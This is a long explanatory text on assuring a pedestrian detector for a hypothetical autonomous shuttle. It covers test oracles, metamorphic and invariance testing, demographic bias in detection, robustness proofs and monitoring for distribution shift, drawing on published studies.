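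These driving experiments all tested models that plan a path or drive, so they give only indirect evidence about a pedestrian detector. The shuttle's team could repeat the experiment on its own detector by training five copies and running each on the 2,000 night encounters. If every copy has a true miss rate of 0.4%, each will usually miss between 3 and 14 people. A wider spread would suggest that the copies handle darkness differently.

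### What counts as a detected pedestrian

The count of 17 misses also depends on the test oracle, the procedure for comparing the detector's output with a reference and deciding what counts as a miss. The reference is usually a set of boxes that people have drawn on the recordings. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices involved, including how closely two boxes must match, which areas count and how to treat an object hidden by another.

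If the reference box around a child is 48 pixels high and the detector reports only the upper 22 pixels at the correct width, the overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover) is 22/48, or 46%. An oracle that requires 50% overlap records a miss, while one that requires 40% records a detection. The nuScenes tracking challenge instead requires the centres of the two objects to be within 2 m of each other on the ground. It also requires the same class, so a pedestrian whom the software reports as a cyclist counts as missed even if the position is correct.

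The timing of errors and detections also matters. Burton wants a requirement to specify how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate. If the detector finds a person in one frame at 25 m and then misses them for two seconds, a lenient oracle records a success, even though the shuttle's tracker needs ten matching frames and so never reports the person to the planner. Hoss also recommends using the time when the detector produces its output, because the vehicle cannot act on an image that the computer is still processing.

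Labellers make mistakes, and they tend to overlook the people who are hardest to see. Reference data can also have the same gaps as the sensors. The nuScenes challenge counts only objects with at least one lidar or radar point on them. The score therefore leaves out any person whom both sensors miss, even though that is when the shuttle depends most on its camera.

The following invented variations all use the shuttle's original recordings. Each row changes one decision.

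| Decision | Misses | Encounters | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 17 | 20,000 | 0.085% | 0.13% |
| Remove five statues labelled as people | 12 | 19,995 | 0.060% | 0.097% |
| Exclude people who are more than half hidden | 10 | 19,200 | 0.052% | 0.088% |
| Add 20 people whom the labellers overlooked | 27 | 20,020 | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Count people reported as cyclists as missed | 26 | 20,000 | 0.13% | 0.18% |

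Removing the statues is a legitimate correction, and it turns a failed test into a passed one. But a team that reviews only the recorded misses will find statues labelled as people and never the people whom the labels omit, so its corrections can only improve the score. The team should also have someone search a random sample of the other recordings for missing labels. Excluding half-hidden people is reasonable only if the safety argument includes another protection for them, such as the lower speed limit beside parked vans.

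Hoss concludes that no definition of a miss can be completely objective, partly because labelling requires judgement. He still considers counts of misses useful in a safety argument if engineers define the oracle clearly. Even a detector with no misses could cause a crash by reporting the wrong position or speed for a person.

### The claim and its conditions

From the original results, the shuttle's team could claim with 95% confidence that this detector misses at most 0.09% of daytime encounters like those in the test set, if the encounters are independent. If encounters on the same drive have the correlation of 0.05 assumed above, the daytime bound rises to about 0.11%, which exceeds the 0.1% target. Under either assumption, the team cannot claim to meet the target for night driving, or for day and night together.

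An assessor needs the following information beside the claim:

- the exact trained network, camera and on-board computer;
- where and when the team recorded the encounters, and how many took place in each condition;
- how many drives they came from, and how the calculation allows for encounters on the same drive;
- the rules for labelling, matching, timing and hidden people, and any that the team changed after seeing the results;
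- how many networks the team tried on the same test set;
- how much retrained copies differed in stress tests.

If the developers retrain the network, they must test it again, preferably on recordings that they have not already used to choose between networks.

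## Require that irrelevant changes leave the output unchanged

The two copies of the shuttle's detector scored equally on held-out recordings, although one relied on the outline of the body and the other on dark trousers against pale paving. The engineers can tell them apart by recolouring the trousers in the recordings and running both copies again. Trouser colour should not affect whether the shuttle detects a person, so every detection that disappears is a fault, which the engineers can find without new labels.

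Engineers call this kind of rule an invariance requirement. It specifies part of an underspecified task. The shuttle's engineers can't fully describe a pedestrian, but they can specify that a pedestrian who puts on a red coat is still a pedestrian. They can also use each such rule to reject some of the networks that score equally well on ordinary tests.

### Two formulas and a tolerance

Let f be the network, x an image and T a change to the image. Exact invariance means

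f(T(x)) = f(x)

Almost any change to an image shifts a network's scores slightly, so engineers allow a tolerance ε on some measure of difference d:

d(f(T(x)), f(x)) ≤ ε

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets one tolerance for the vehicle's path and another for the detected objects. In one test, a generative model adds snow to a road scene but keeps the lane's direction, so the path should stay within its tolerance.

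A tolerance on the confidence score alone can mislead. If the shuttle reports a person when the score is above 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 is harmless, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 means it no longer reports the person. The shuttle's team should therefore compare decisions as well as scores.

Some changes ought to alter the output in a predictable way. If the person moves ten pixels to the right in the image, the box should move with them. This is equivariance:

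f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

Here T′ is the matching change to the output. When engineers mirror an image 1,280 pixels wide, a box 40 pixels wide that starts at pixel 200 should then start at 1,280 − 200 − 40 = 1,040.

Other rules specify only the direction in which the output should change. For example, one rule in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a vehicle to slow down when day changes to night. Software testers call all these rules metamorphic relations. Checking them, called metamorphic testing, is useful when nobody knows the correct output for an input but people can say how two outputs should compare.

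### From a hazard to a violation rate

For the invented shuttle, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The engineers choose an attribute from the hazard analysis, here the colour of clothes, because dark trousers on wet asphalt appeared there as a possible triggering condition.
2. They choose a transformation: software that recolours the clothes and leaves the body, the shadow and the street alone.
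3. They set its range. It includes the colours that people in the city wear, but no image in which a human observer could no longer find the person.
4. They take 3,000 encounters in which the detector found the person in time, recolour each one once and run the detector again.
5. They count the people whom the detector now misses and report the rate with its interval.

If the detector loses 12 people, the violation rate is 0.40%, with a 95% interval from 0.21% to 0.70%. Testing twenty colours per encounter would produce 60,000 pairs, but pairs from the same encounter would not be independent, just as video frames from the same approach are not.

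A violation rate adds to the overall miss rate in proportion to how often the changed condition occurs. If 5% of real encounters involve dark clothes on wet asphalt, and the recoloured images are a fair substitute for them, the weakness adds 0.05 × 0.40%, or 0.02 percentage points, to the miss rate, which is a fifth of what the shuttle's target permits. The engineers should also recolour the encounters in which the detector originally missed the person. A colour change that makes someone detectable does no harm in itself, but it shows that the network depends on colour.

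### Let people set the range

The third step is the hardest to justify, because enough artificial fog will hide any person in an image. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human perception to set the limit on such changes. If a change to an image does not affect a human viewer's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

Image changes need a common scale because brightening helps in a dark image and hurts in a bright one. The study uses an existing measure, visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. The visual change is Δv = 1 − VIF, but it counts as zero if people cannot notice the change or if it improves the image.

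About 2,000 people recruited online looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and judged whether each one showed a car. The experiment covered eight changes, including blur, frost and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each change and five judgements per image. The tolerated range ends where people's accuracy, or the agreement between their judgements of the original and the altered image, drops significantly. For frost on ordinary photographs, the limit was Δv = 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for agreement. For random colour changes, both limits were 0.48.

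Hu and colleagues turn these limits into two requirements. The first, correctness-preservation, is that a model must be at least as accurate on altered images within the range as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, can be checked without correct labels. It is met if alterations within the range change the model's answers no more often than very slight alterations do.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. This is less bad than it sounds, because a model passes only if the data show that it does no worse at all on altered images. A model that was exactly as accurate on altered images as on originals would pass only about 5% of the time. ResNet-50 failed on noisy images with an estimated loss of 0.45 percentage points and an upper bound of about 1.5. The shuttle's team would do better to state a small permitted loss and test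 against that.

The consistency requirement separated models in ways that a benchmark had not. On small frosted photographs, a model called RLAT scored 98.8% on the usual benchmark and a standard model scored 97.5%. But within the range of frost that people tolerate, RLAT changed 5.7% of its answers and the standard model changed 4.4%.

Hu and colleagues also highlight a less convincing example, a model they describe as accurate but inconsistent on compressed images. According to their table, the model was wrong on 0.6% of originals and 3.4% of compressed images, yet 6.4% of its answers changed. The only possible answers were car and no car, so whenever the answer changed, the model was wrong on either the original or the compressed image. At most 4.0% of answers can therefore have changed. Either one of the figures is wrong or they don't describe the same images.

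A larger follow-up by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 14 image changes, 16 categories and 7,718 participants. It averaged performance over the range from an untouched image to one with no visual information left. No model matched people in both accuracy and consistency throughout. Different types of noise affected people similarly, so one human experiment may be enough to set a limit for several types. The network still has to be tested on each type, because their effects on networks differed.

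The limits do not transfer to other kinds of image. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on very small ones. The shuttle's engineers would have to repeat the experiment with images from their own camera, containing pedestrians about 48 pixels high. A driver can also look for longer than 200 milliseconds, so a requirement based on the measured range may omit images that an attentive driver could handle. The scale suits changes in blur, noise and brightness, but not changes to the pedestrian such as a new coat or an umbrella. For those, the engineers would have to ask people directly whether they can still find the person.

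### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Engineers also need a systematic way to choose the attributes. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that the vehicle stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives 17 requirements for the detector and its data. From 50 m away, the detector must find everyone on or near the crossing. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five and misplace them by no more than 50 cm. It must do this in every situation within the operational design domain, and despite defined faults such as a scratched lens.

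"Every situation" is an invariance requirement that doesn't specify which changes should leave the output unchanged. The data requirements list these, including changes in weather, lighting, people's age, size and pose, distance, and how much of the person is hidden.

The 50 m figure doesn't follow from its stated basis. A car that starts at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h each second stops after three seconds and 25 m. It would travel 50 m in that time only if it didn't brake. This error makes the requirement stricter, but a similar one could as easily have made it looser.

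Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a public set of driving videos, JAAD, against the list. The videos contain no fog, no umbrellas, nobody running and nobody with a visible disability, and most of the pedestrians are much closer than 50 m. A test on these videos therefore can't show whether such attributes affect detection. For size and concealment it can. The table gives the miss rates of their experimental network in per cent, averaged over settings with different numbers of false alarms:

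| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8 | 54.1 | 62.2 |
| 75–100 | 20.2 | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| 100–200 | 8.0 | 16.1 | 25.7 |
| 200–400 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 19.1 |
| 400–600 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 31.0 |

The requirement is the same for small images, even though they contain less information and some loss is understandable, because the vehicle must stop for distant people too. The child the shuttle must detect at 25 m is 48 pixels high, just below the worst row.

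### Metamorphic tests of driving models

The first metamorphic tests of driving networks used simple effects. DeepTest imitated camera disturbances, and DeepRoad changed the surroundings in an image and looked for inconsistent driving. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites DeepRoad as an early representative example.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. Language models turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations such as "given an intersection, when a red light appears, the vehicle should slow down". Other models choose a suitable recording, edit the image and generate a short video from it. The tests covered six research models that predict steering and speed, none of them a production system. Depending on the model, the output violated a relation in 9% to 28% of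 the German tests and 12% to 22% of the Californian ones.

These rates depend partly on the quality of the test. Only 41% of the generated German pairs and 48% of the Californian ones passed automatic checks that the road type had stayed the same, the relation made sense and the edit was visible. Fifteen licensed drivers then judged 118 of the valid pairs. Both the relation and the drivers detected a violation in 29% of cases, only the relation did in 15%, and only the drivers did in 19%. Drivers therefore accepted about a third of the behaviour that the relations reported as violations, and the relations missed about two fifths of the behaviour that drivers objected to.

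In one of the disagreements, a model kept its speed in a video with snow, which broke the relation, but drivers thought the speed was reasonable. In another video, a model slowed for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but drivers expected it to stop.

Even deciding which changes are irrelevant has proved difficult in recent work on larger driving models. The data generator described in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) recorded whether each altered traffic situation should change the vehicle's path. About 7% of its "yes" answers and 3% of its "no" answers were wrong, so the developers had a second language model recheck every case. If 3% of the pairs in an invariance test actually require a different path, a flawless driver will appear to fail on those pairs.

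*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits camera images to find out what a planner responds to. Its listed failures include some edits that left the path unchanged and, as a separate category, edits to objects that do not matter for driving, such as an extra pedestrian on the pavement away from the route. In an invariance test, an unchanged path after an edit to an irrelevant object might be the right result.

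### Children, skin tone and darkness

Engineers cannot easily turn a photograph of an adult into one of the same person as a child. To check that age does not affect detection, they compare the miss rates of two groups and limit the difference:

|m₁ − m₂| ≤ δ

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse performance on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the comparison with eight neural-network detectors and 8,311 street images, in which they labelled people's age and gender. Skin-tone labels existed for one American dataset. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. Some of the miss rates, in per cent, were:

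| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The average gap was 20 percentage points, and a child was 1.8 times as likely as an adult to go undetected. With Faster RCNN, a child was five times as likely. This gap is hard to see in the overall miss rate because only 591 of the 20,115 age labels were for children. Faster RCNN, for example, missed only 5.9% of children and adults combined.

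The average gap for skin tone was 0.4 points, but its direction varied between detectors. Three of the four general object detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, but not significantly. The result is based on 789 labels for darker skin, and applying it to another city or camera would be rash. By day, the detectors missed men and women at similar rates, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a difference that was significant for six of the eight detectors.

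Comparing groups is weaker than comparing pairs because the groups may differ in other ways. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are smaller in the image. The shuttle's engineers could check this by comparing 1 m tall children at 25 m with 1.75 m tall adults at about 44 m, since both are 48 pixels high. If the detection gap disappears, a higher-resolution camera should help. If it remains, the training data may contain too few children, though children are in the same danger whatever the cause until the engineers close the gap.

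They must also limit each group's miss rate, not only the difference between groups. CSP had an age gap of 13 points against YOLOX's 30, yet it missed more children and three times as many adults. For the shuttle, this means showing that the detector misses no more than 0.1% of children. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 encounters with children and no misses, or 100,000 encounters in all if children make up 3% of them.

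### Where such requirements go wrong

A detector that never reports anything satisfies every invariance requirement in this section. Correctness-preservation has a milder form of the same weakness. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a model passes despite recognising only one image in three, both before and after brightening. The shuttle's team therefore needs to make separate claims about the ordinary miss rate and the violation rate.

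A wrong invariance does more harm, because it can remove a cue that the vehicle needs. If the developers train the shuttle's network to ignore colour because clothes come in all colours, and the same network also classifies traffic lights, it may stop distinguishing red from green. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, changing a light from red to green made the planner extend its path, as it should. Even the colour of clothes matters for some outputs, since a uniform helps to identify a police officer directing traffic. The engineers should tie each requirement to one object and one output, for example "the colour of a person's clothes shall not affect whether the detector reports a person."

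A rule about other road users can have a similar problem. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* includes the rule that a vehicle avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when more actors appear. If one of them is standing where the vehicle is about to swerve, following the rule would cause a collision.

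Generated images raise a different doubt, because a network may react to traces of the editing software. When AutoMT added pedestrians to one scene, the trees vanished. Li and colleagues avoided generated images for this reason. Liang and colleagues reply that a failure to slow for an added pedestrian is still a valid concern, and that better editing software can replace the present tools. Their first point is reasonable for violations, because engineers can investigate each one. For example, the shuttle's team could ask a volunteer to cross the same wet street in a pale coat and then in a dark one. If the detector passes on unrealistic images, the team has no failure to restage, so it would also need pairs of real images for a random sample of the passes.

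The list of transformations also remains incomplete. The position paper *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and Hawkins, 2025) argues that writing a requirement for every possible degradation of a sensor becomes unmanageable and still leaves gaps. It proposes that domain, sensor and safety experts instead combine known sources of image degradation with the situations in the operational design domain. The number of combinations grows quickly, with 14 changes giving 91 pairs and 364 triples. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses a search algorithm to look for small combinations of changes that alter a model's output most, and this found failures more effectively than random choice did. The models tested identified rubbish under water, so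 the benefit for street scenes is plausible but unproven.

Developers can make the list look more complete than it is by training on the same transformations they later test. A detector trained on artificial rain will probably pass a test with artificial rain. To learn something about how the detector handles changes nobody listed, the shuttle's team could keep a few transformations out of training, as it does with whole days of driving, and then test the detector on them.

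### What a proof can cover

All these tests try a sample of changes. A formal robustness proof covers every change in a defined set, including those that nobody tried. For one image x and a limit r, it establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

One method gives each pixel a range and calculates the resulting range of values at every unit of the network. Suppose the output unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its value must then lie between 0.6 and 0.9. If the network reports a person whenever this value is above 0.5, no permitted change can make it miss the person. The ranges grow over many layers because the calculation allows combinations of extreme values that could not occur together, and in a large network they may become too wide to prove anything.

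Randomised smoothing avoids this calculation. The system adds random noise to the image many times and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies, more than half, receives that answer, then no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and length means the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. Engineers have to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level.

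With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels has about 3.7 million values. Brightening all of them equally reaches R at a change of about 0.0003 each, less than a tenth of one step on the usual 256-level scale. The guarantee covers every pattern of change up to size R, but a cloud passing over the sun changes the image by many times that amount.

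Hu and colleagues also complained in 2022 that existing verification covered only small, almost imperceptible changes. Engineers can sometimes go further when a single number describes the change. For brightness, they can divide the range into many short intervals and try to prove that the output stays the same within each one. No comparable formula describes all the ways rain changes a street's appearance or an umbrella changes a person's outline.

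Such a proof also covers only the engineers' starting images and variations of them, so it needs no mathematical description of all street images, unlike the proof of correctness that Gauerhof, Munk and Burton considered unrealistic. The shuttle's team could use it for slight sensor noise added to each test image. But if the detector missed the woman in the original image, the proof would show that it also misses her in every noisy version.

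## Review how operating conditions differ from the data

All the results so far come from recordings, and the hypothetical shuttle's city will keep changing after the team records it. In a review of distributional shift, engineers identify how operating conditions differ from the training and test data, estimate how the differences affect the miss rate, and decide which old results they can still use.

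### List what can change

The shuttle's engineers could begin with a table like this one:

| Change | Example | What to do with the old test results |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The route now includes a street with dark arcades | Keep them only for the kinds of street in the recordings |
| Season | In December it is dark by five o'clock | Reweight them, if there are enough night recordings |
| Road users | People start riding electric scooters | Add recordings of riders and test on those |
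| Traffic rules | Cyclists may now ride against a one-way street | Keep them for detection, but repeat the hazard analysis |
| Sensors | The new camera has a wider lens | Replace them with tests on images from the new camera |
| Upstream software | The supplier changes how the camera sharpens images | Process the stored raw images again and repeat the test |

The remedy in the last row works only if the team has kept the raw images. A small hardware change can make a requirement inadequate. If the wider lens has a focal length of 900 pixels instead of 1,200, the child at 25 m is 36 pixels high instead of 48, so a test of people at least 48 pixels high no longer covers her.

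Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of things in the world, such as weather and road users, from the distribution of sensor data, such as pixels. Engineers have to compare the data at both levels because either distribution can change with little change in the other. For example, a new camera changes nearly every pixel even if the street is the same, while the arrival of a few electric scooters hardly affects the average pixel.

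### Compare the data with a drift test

The team can measure the share of encounters that happen in each kind of light, weather and location, and with each kind of road user. The operating data must be a random sample of encounters. If the shuttle uploads only those in which it braked hard, the data will differ from the test set even if nothing in the city has changed.

At the level of the image, engineers can use a statistical test such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose they calculate the average brightness of each encounter. For any brightness b, let F(b) be the share of test encounters that are no brighter than b, and G(b) the same share in operation. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

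D = max |F(b) − G(b)|

If the two distributions were the same, a gap above about 1.36√(2/n) would arise by chance only 5% of the time, where n is the number of independent encounters in each set. This limit is 4.3 percentage points for 2,000 encounters in each set and 0.6 for 100,000.

With enough data, the test flags even tiny changes. It also flags changes that probably help the detector, such as the city installing brighter street lamps.

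A comparison of brightness can miss a dangerous change. Suppose riders on electric scooters come to make up 0.5% of encounters and the detector misses half of them. This adds 0.25 percentage points to the miss rate, which is 2.5 times the shuttle's allowance. But the true gap in brightness cannot exceed 0.5 points, far below the limit of 4.3, because only 0.5% of encounters have changed. The gap may well be zero, since a scooter rider is about as bright as a pedestrian.

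*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, regardless of which part of the distribution has changed. Engineers can test the failure rate itself instead of testing for any shift. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), an alarm means that the average risk since deployment has exceeded the nominal risk by more than a set tolerance. The test is sequential, so engineers can check the result repeatedly without raising the chance of a false alarm above a chosen level.

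For the shuttle, the nominal miss rate could be the measured 0.085% and the tolerance 0.015 percentage points, which sets the limit at the 0.1% target. Someone must then identify the people the camera missed. Lidar will reveal many of them, but staff will find those missed by both sensors only if they review a random sample of the video.

Small increases take a long time to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay in detecting a rise in the loss varies inversely with the size of the rise. Even with a single test planned in advance, the shuttle's team would need about 12,000 encounters for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.19%, and about 170,000 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%.

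### Re-estimate the miss rate

Engineers would like to convert the size of a shift directly into a limit on the harm. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the test data and q(x) its probability in operation. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on input x, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a miss. If the correct answers have not changed, ℓ(x) is the same in both settings, and the rise in the failure rate is

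Σ (q(x) − p(x)) ℓ(x) ≤ TV

The sum is largest when the detector always fails on the inputs that have become more common and never fails on the others. It then equals the total increase in probability, which is half the total absolute change because the total increase and total decrease are equal.

The bound is correct but of little use for a strict target. A distance of 5% would allow a miss rate of 0.1% to rise to 5.1%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a similar result for conformal risk control, which uses sample data to choose a detector's confidence threshold so that its expected loss stays within a budget. Under an arbitrary shift, this guarantee weakens in proportion to the total variation distance, which is unknown in practice.

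Engineers can estimate a lower limit on the total variation distance (TV) by training a classifier to tell test images from operating images. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of 52.5% on new images indicates a distance of at least about 5%. Failing to build a good classifier doesn't provide the upper limit that a safety claim needs, because a better classifier might show that the distance is greater.

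Reweighting gives a much more precise answer when the engineers know which conditions have changed. If q(c) is the share of encounters in condition c and m(c) the miss rate there, the new miss rate is

Σ q(c) m(c)

The shuttle's detector missed 0.05% of people by day and 0.4% by night, and a tenth of the test encounters took place at night. If that share rises to 40% in winter, the expected miss rate rises from 0.085% to 0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 0.4%, or 0.19%. The total variation distance between the test and winter distributions is 30% even if nothing else changes, so the general bound would allow a miss rate of about 30%.

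The new estimate depends heavily on only eight misses at night, which supply 84% of it because each night encounter now has a weight of four and each day encounter a weight of two thirds. If the engineers use the upper bounds of 0.087% by day and 0.72% by night, the estimate rises to 0.34%.

Reweighting assumes that the miss rate within each condition stays the same. If the team recorded all its night encounters on dry summer evenings, the 0.4% may be far too low for a wet November night. The engineers could split "night" into dry and wet, but they would have no wet-night recordings to reweight.

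Reweighting also cannot correct old labels after a concept shift, such as the addition of a new class for scooter riders. In practice, label definitions and sensors can change at the same time. *RoAD Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested lidar classifiers on three driving datasets while splitting some classes and adding new ones. The classifiers transferred poorly to the new and split classes, and to objects other than vehicles.

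### Decide which evidence still holds

The engineers can reweight the results for tested conditions and assume the worst case for untested ones. Suppose the shuttle runs only by day, where the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.087%, which is 0.013 percentage points below the target. If the detector might miss everyone in untested conditions, those conditions may account for no more than 13 in 100,000 encounters. To support that claim by the rule of three, the team would have to review about 23,000 randomly sampled encounters and find none in an untested condition.

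The calculation can also show how much night driving the timetable can include. At the measured rates, the shuttle meets its target if at most 14% of encounters are at night, but at the upper bounds the limit is about 2%. The team could restrict evening service for now and collect more night recordings to narrow the gap between the two limits.

ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor the system in the field, so that they can check their risk estimates and identify new risks as the surroundings change. For the shuttle, the safety argument could name these events as reasons for a new review:

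- a new street, a new city or longer service hours;
- the first day of a season that the recordings do not cover;
- a new camera, mounting position or image-processing program;
- any change to the network's parameters;
- a new traffic rule or kind of road user;
- a share of night encounters above the stated limit;
- an alarm from the test of the miss rate, or an incident that fits no listed condition.

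Some of these events happen on known dates, so the team can plan for them. Scooters may arrive gradually, so the engineers also need to repeat the comparison by a fixed date, even if nobody has noticed a change.

### Losses in new cities

How much a model's performance drops in a new place varies widely. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the SparseDrive planner only on nuScenes recordings from Boston and tested it on nuScenes recordings from three districts of Singapore. *RoCA* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a small version of the same planner, as well as results after further training on data from the new city. Both studies measure the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, and how often the planned path would hit something.

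| Study | Trained on | Tested in | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Boston | Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| | Boston | Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| | Boston | One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| | Boston | Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| *RoCA* | Boston | Singapore | 0.90 m | 0.17% |
| | Boston, then Singapore | Singapore | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
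| | Singapore | Boston | 1.01 m | 0.24% |
| | Singapore, then Boston | Boston | 0.67 m | 0.12% |

In the first study, the collision rate in Holland Village is about 50 times the rate in Boston, but that ratio is not very reliable. The usual nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples from Boston and Singapore combined, so a rate of 0.01% amounts to less than one collision. (Fractions are possible because the rate is averaged over three time horizons.) The increase in path error is stronger evidence, and it appears in every district.

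Path error is nearly the same in Queenstown and One-North, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. A team that compared only path errors would have judged the two districts about equally difficult. Both studies also replay recorded drives, so neither shows what would happen after the planner's first mistake.

Fang and colleagues propose adjusting a small part of the network during driving, to make it more confident in what it perceives and to bring its earlier plans closer to the vehicle's later movement. In One-North, this reduced the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. It also complicates a safety argument, because the network on the road is no longer exactly the one engineers tested. The method accepts an adjustment only if it would have improved an earlier plan, and Fang and colleagues note that this does not directly check collision safety. An assessor would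 need evidence about the whole adjustment procedure.

### Losses in new weather and with new sensors

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Mean average precision fell by up to 62.9% at night. This metric combines misses and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many people a detector would miss at the threshold used in a vehicle.

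Mahin and colleagues attribute the loss solely to the change of environment, but their training and test images come from different datasets, so the loss also reflects any differences in cameras, streets and labelling. A test on clear daytime images from ACDC would have helped separate these effects from the weather.

Taylor and colleagues instead examined the decision threshold, in a preprint on unfinished work. They kept one detector unchanged and set its threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in clear daytime images from BDD100K. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Thresholds set separately for the night images kept misses within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a shuttle to brake for each one.

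The same weather can affect two planners differently. When Fang and colleagues added artificial fog to nuScenes images, the collision rate of the planner UniAD rose from 0.29% to 0.32%, while ST-P3's rose from 1.61% to 5.38%. Artificial snow raised UniAD's rate to 0.97%. The shuttle's team therefore can't apply a published figure for fog to its own detector.

Two lidar studies help separate the effects of place and sensor. In *AutoExpert* (2025), a detector trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset did much worse on nuScenes. The study attributes this to the different lidar sensors, but the two datasets also cover different cities. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) describes a test in which models trained on nuScenes labelled lidar points recorded in Paris with the same type of sensor. None did consistently well across all classes. Using the same type of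 sensor is therefore not enough to make old results valid in a new city.

Better perception would not remove every loss in performance. *Fail2Drive* (2026) compares seven learned driving models in simulation, on familiar routes and on changed ones. Their scores were on average 16.3% lower on the changed routes. One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives information about its surroundings directly from the simulator instead of interpreting camera images. Its score fell by 25.0%, more than the scores of three strong models that relied on sensors.

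### More data and more variety

If training data covered enough cities and weather, a new city might contain few conditions that were new to the model, and the review might add little. Some evidence supports this. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) trained a planner further on three of the four cities in the nuPlan dataset, leaving out Singapore. The planner's sideways error in Singapore fell from 8.64 m to 5.60 m, even though traffic there keeps to the left. *DeepUrban* (2026) finds that adding locations to the training data improves predictions of how road users will move. *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (2025) summarises two earlier studies in which general object detectors, trained on broader data, transferred better than specialised pedestrian detectors.

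But an error of 5.60 m is still wider than a traffic lane. DeepUrban also reports a benefit from data recorded in the area where the model will operate, and the table above shows how much RoCA's planner gained from local training. Broad training did not reliably help in Fail2Drive, where a model built on a network pretrained on images and text lost 23.1%.

The size of a dataset is also a poor measure of its variety. *BMD-45* (2026) compares vehicle detectors for fixed traffic cameras. One was trained on UA-DETRAC, a dataset from elsewhere with 1.21 million labelled boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, so each vehicle appears about 150 times on average. This detector had a mean average precision of 0.336 on the new cameras, compared with 0.838 for one trained on local images.

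A small amount of local data can help if engineers choose it well. In RoCA, further training on a random 15% of the Singapore data reduced the Boston planner's path error only from 0.90 m to 0.82 m, and its collision rate rose slightly. Training with RoCA's own method on the same amount of data, selected where its predictions were most uncertain, reduced the error to 0.56 m and the collision rate from 0.17% to 0.10%.

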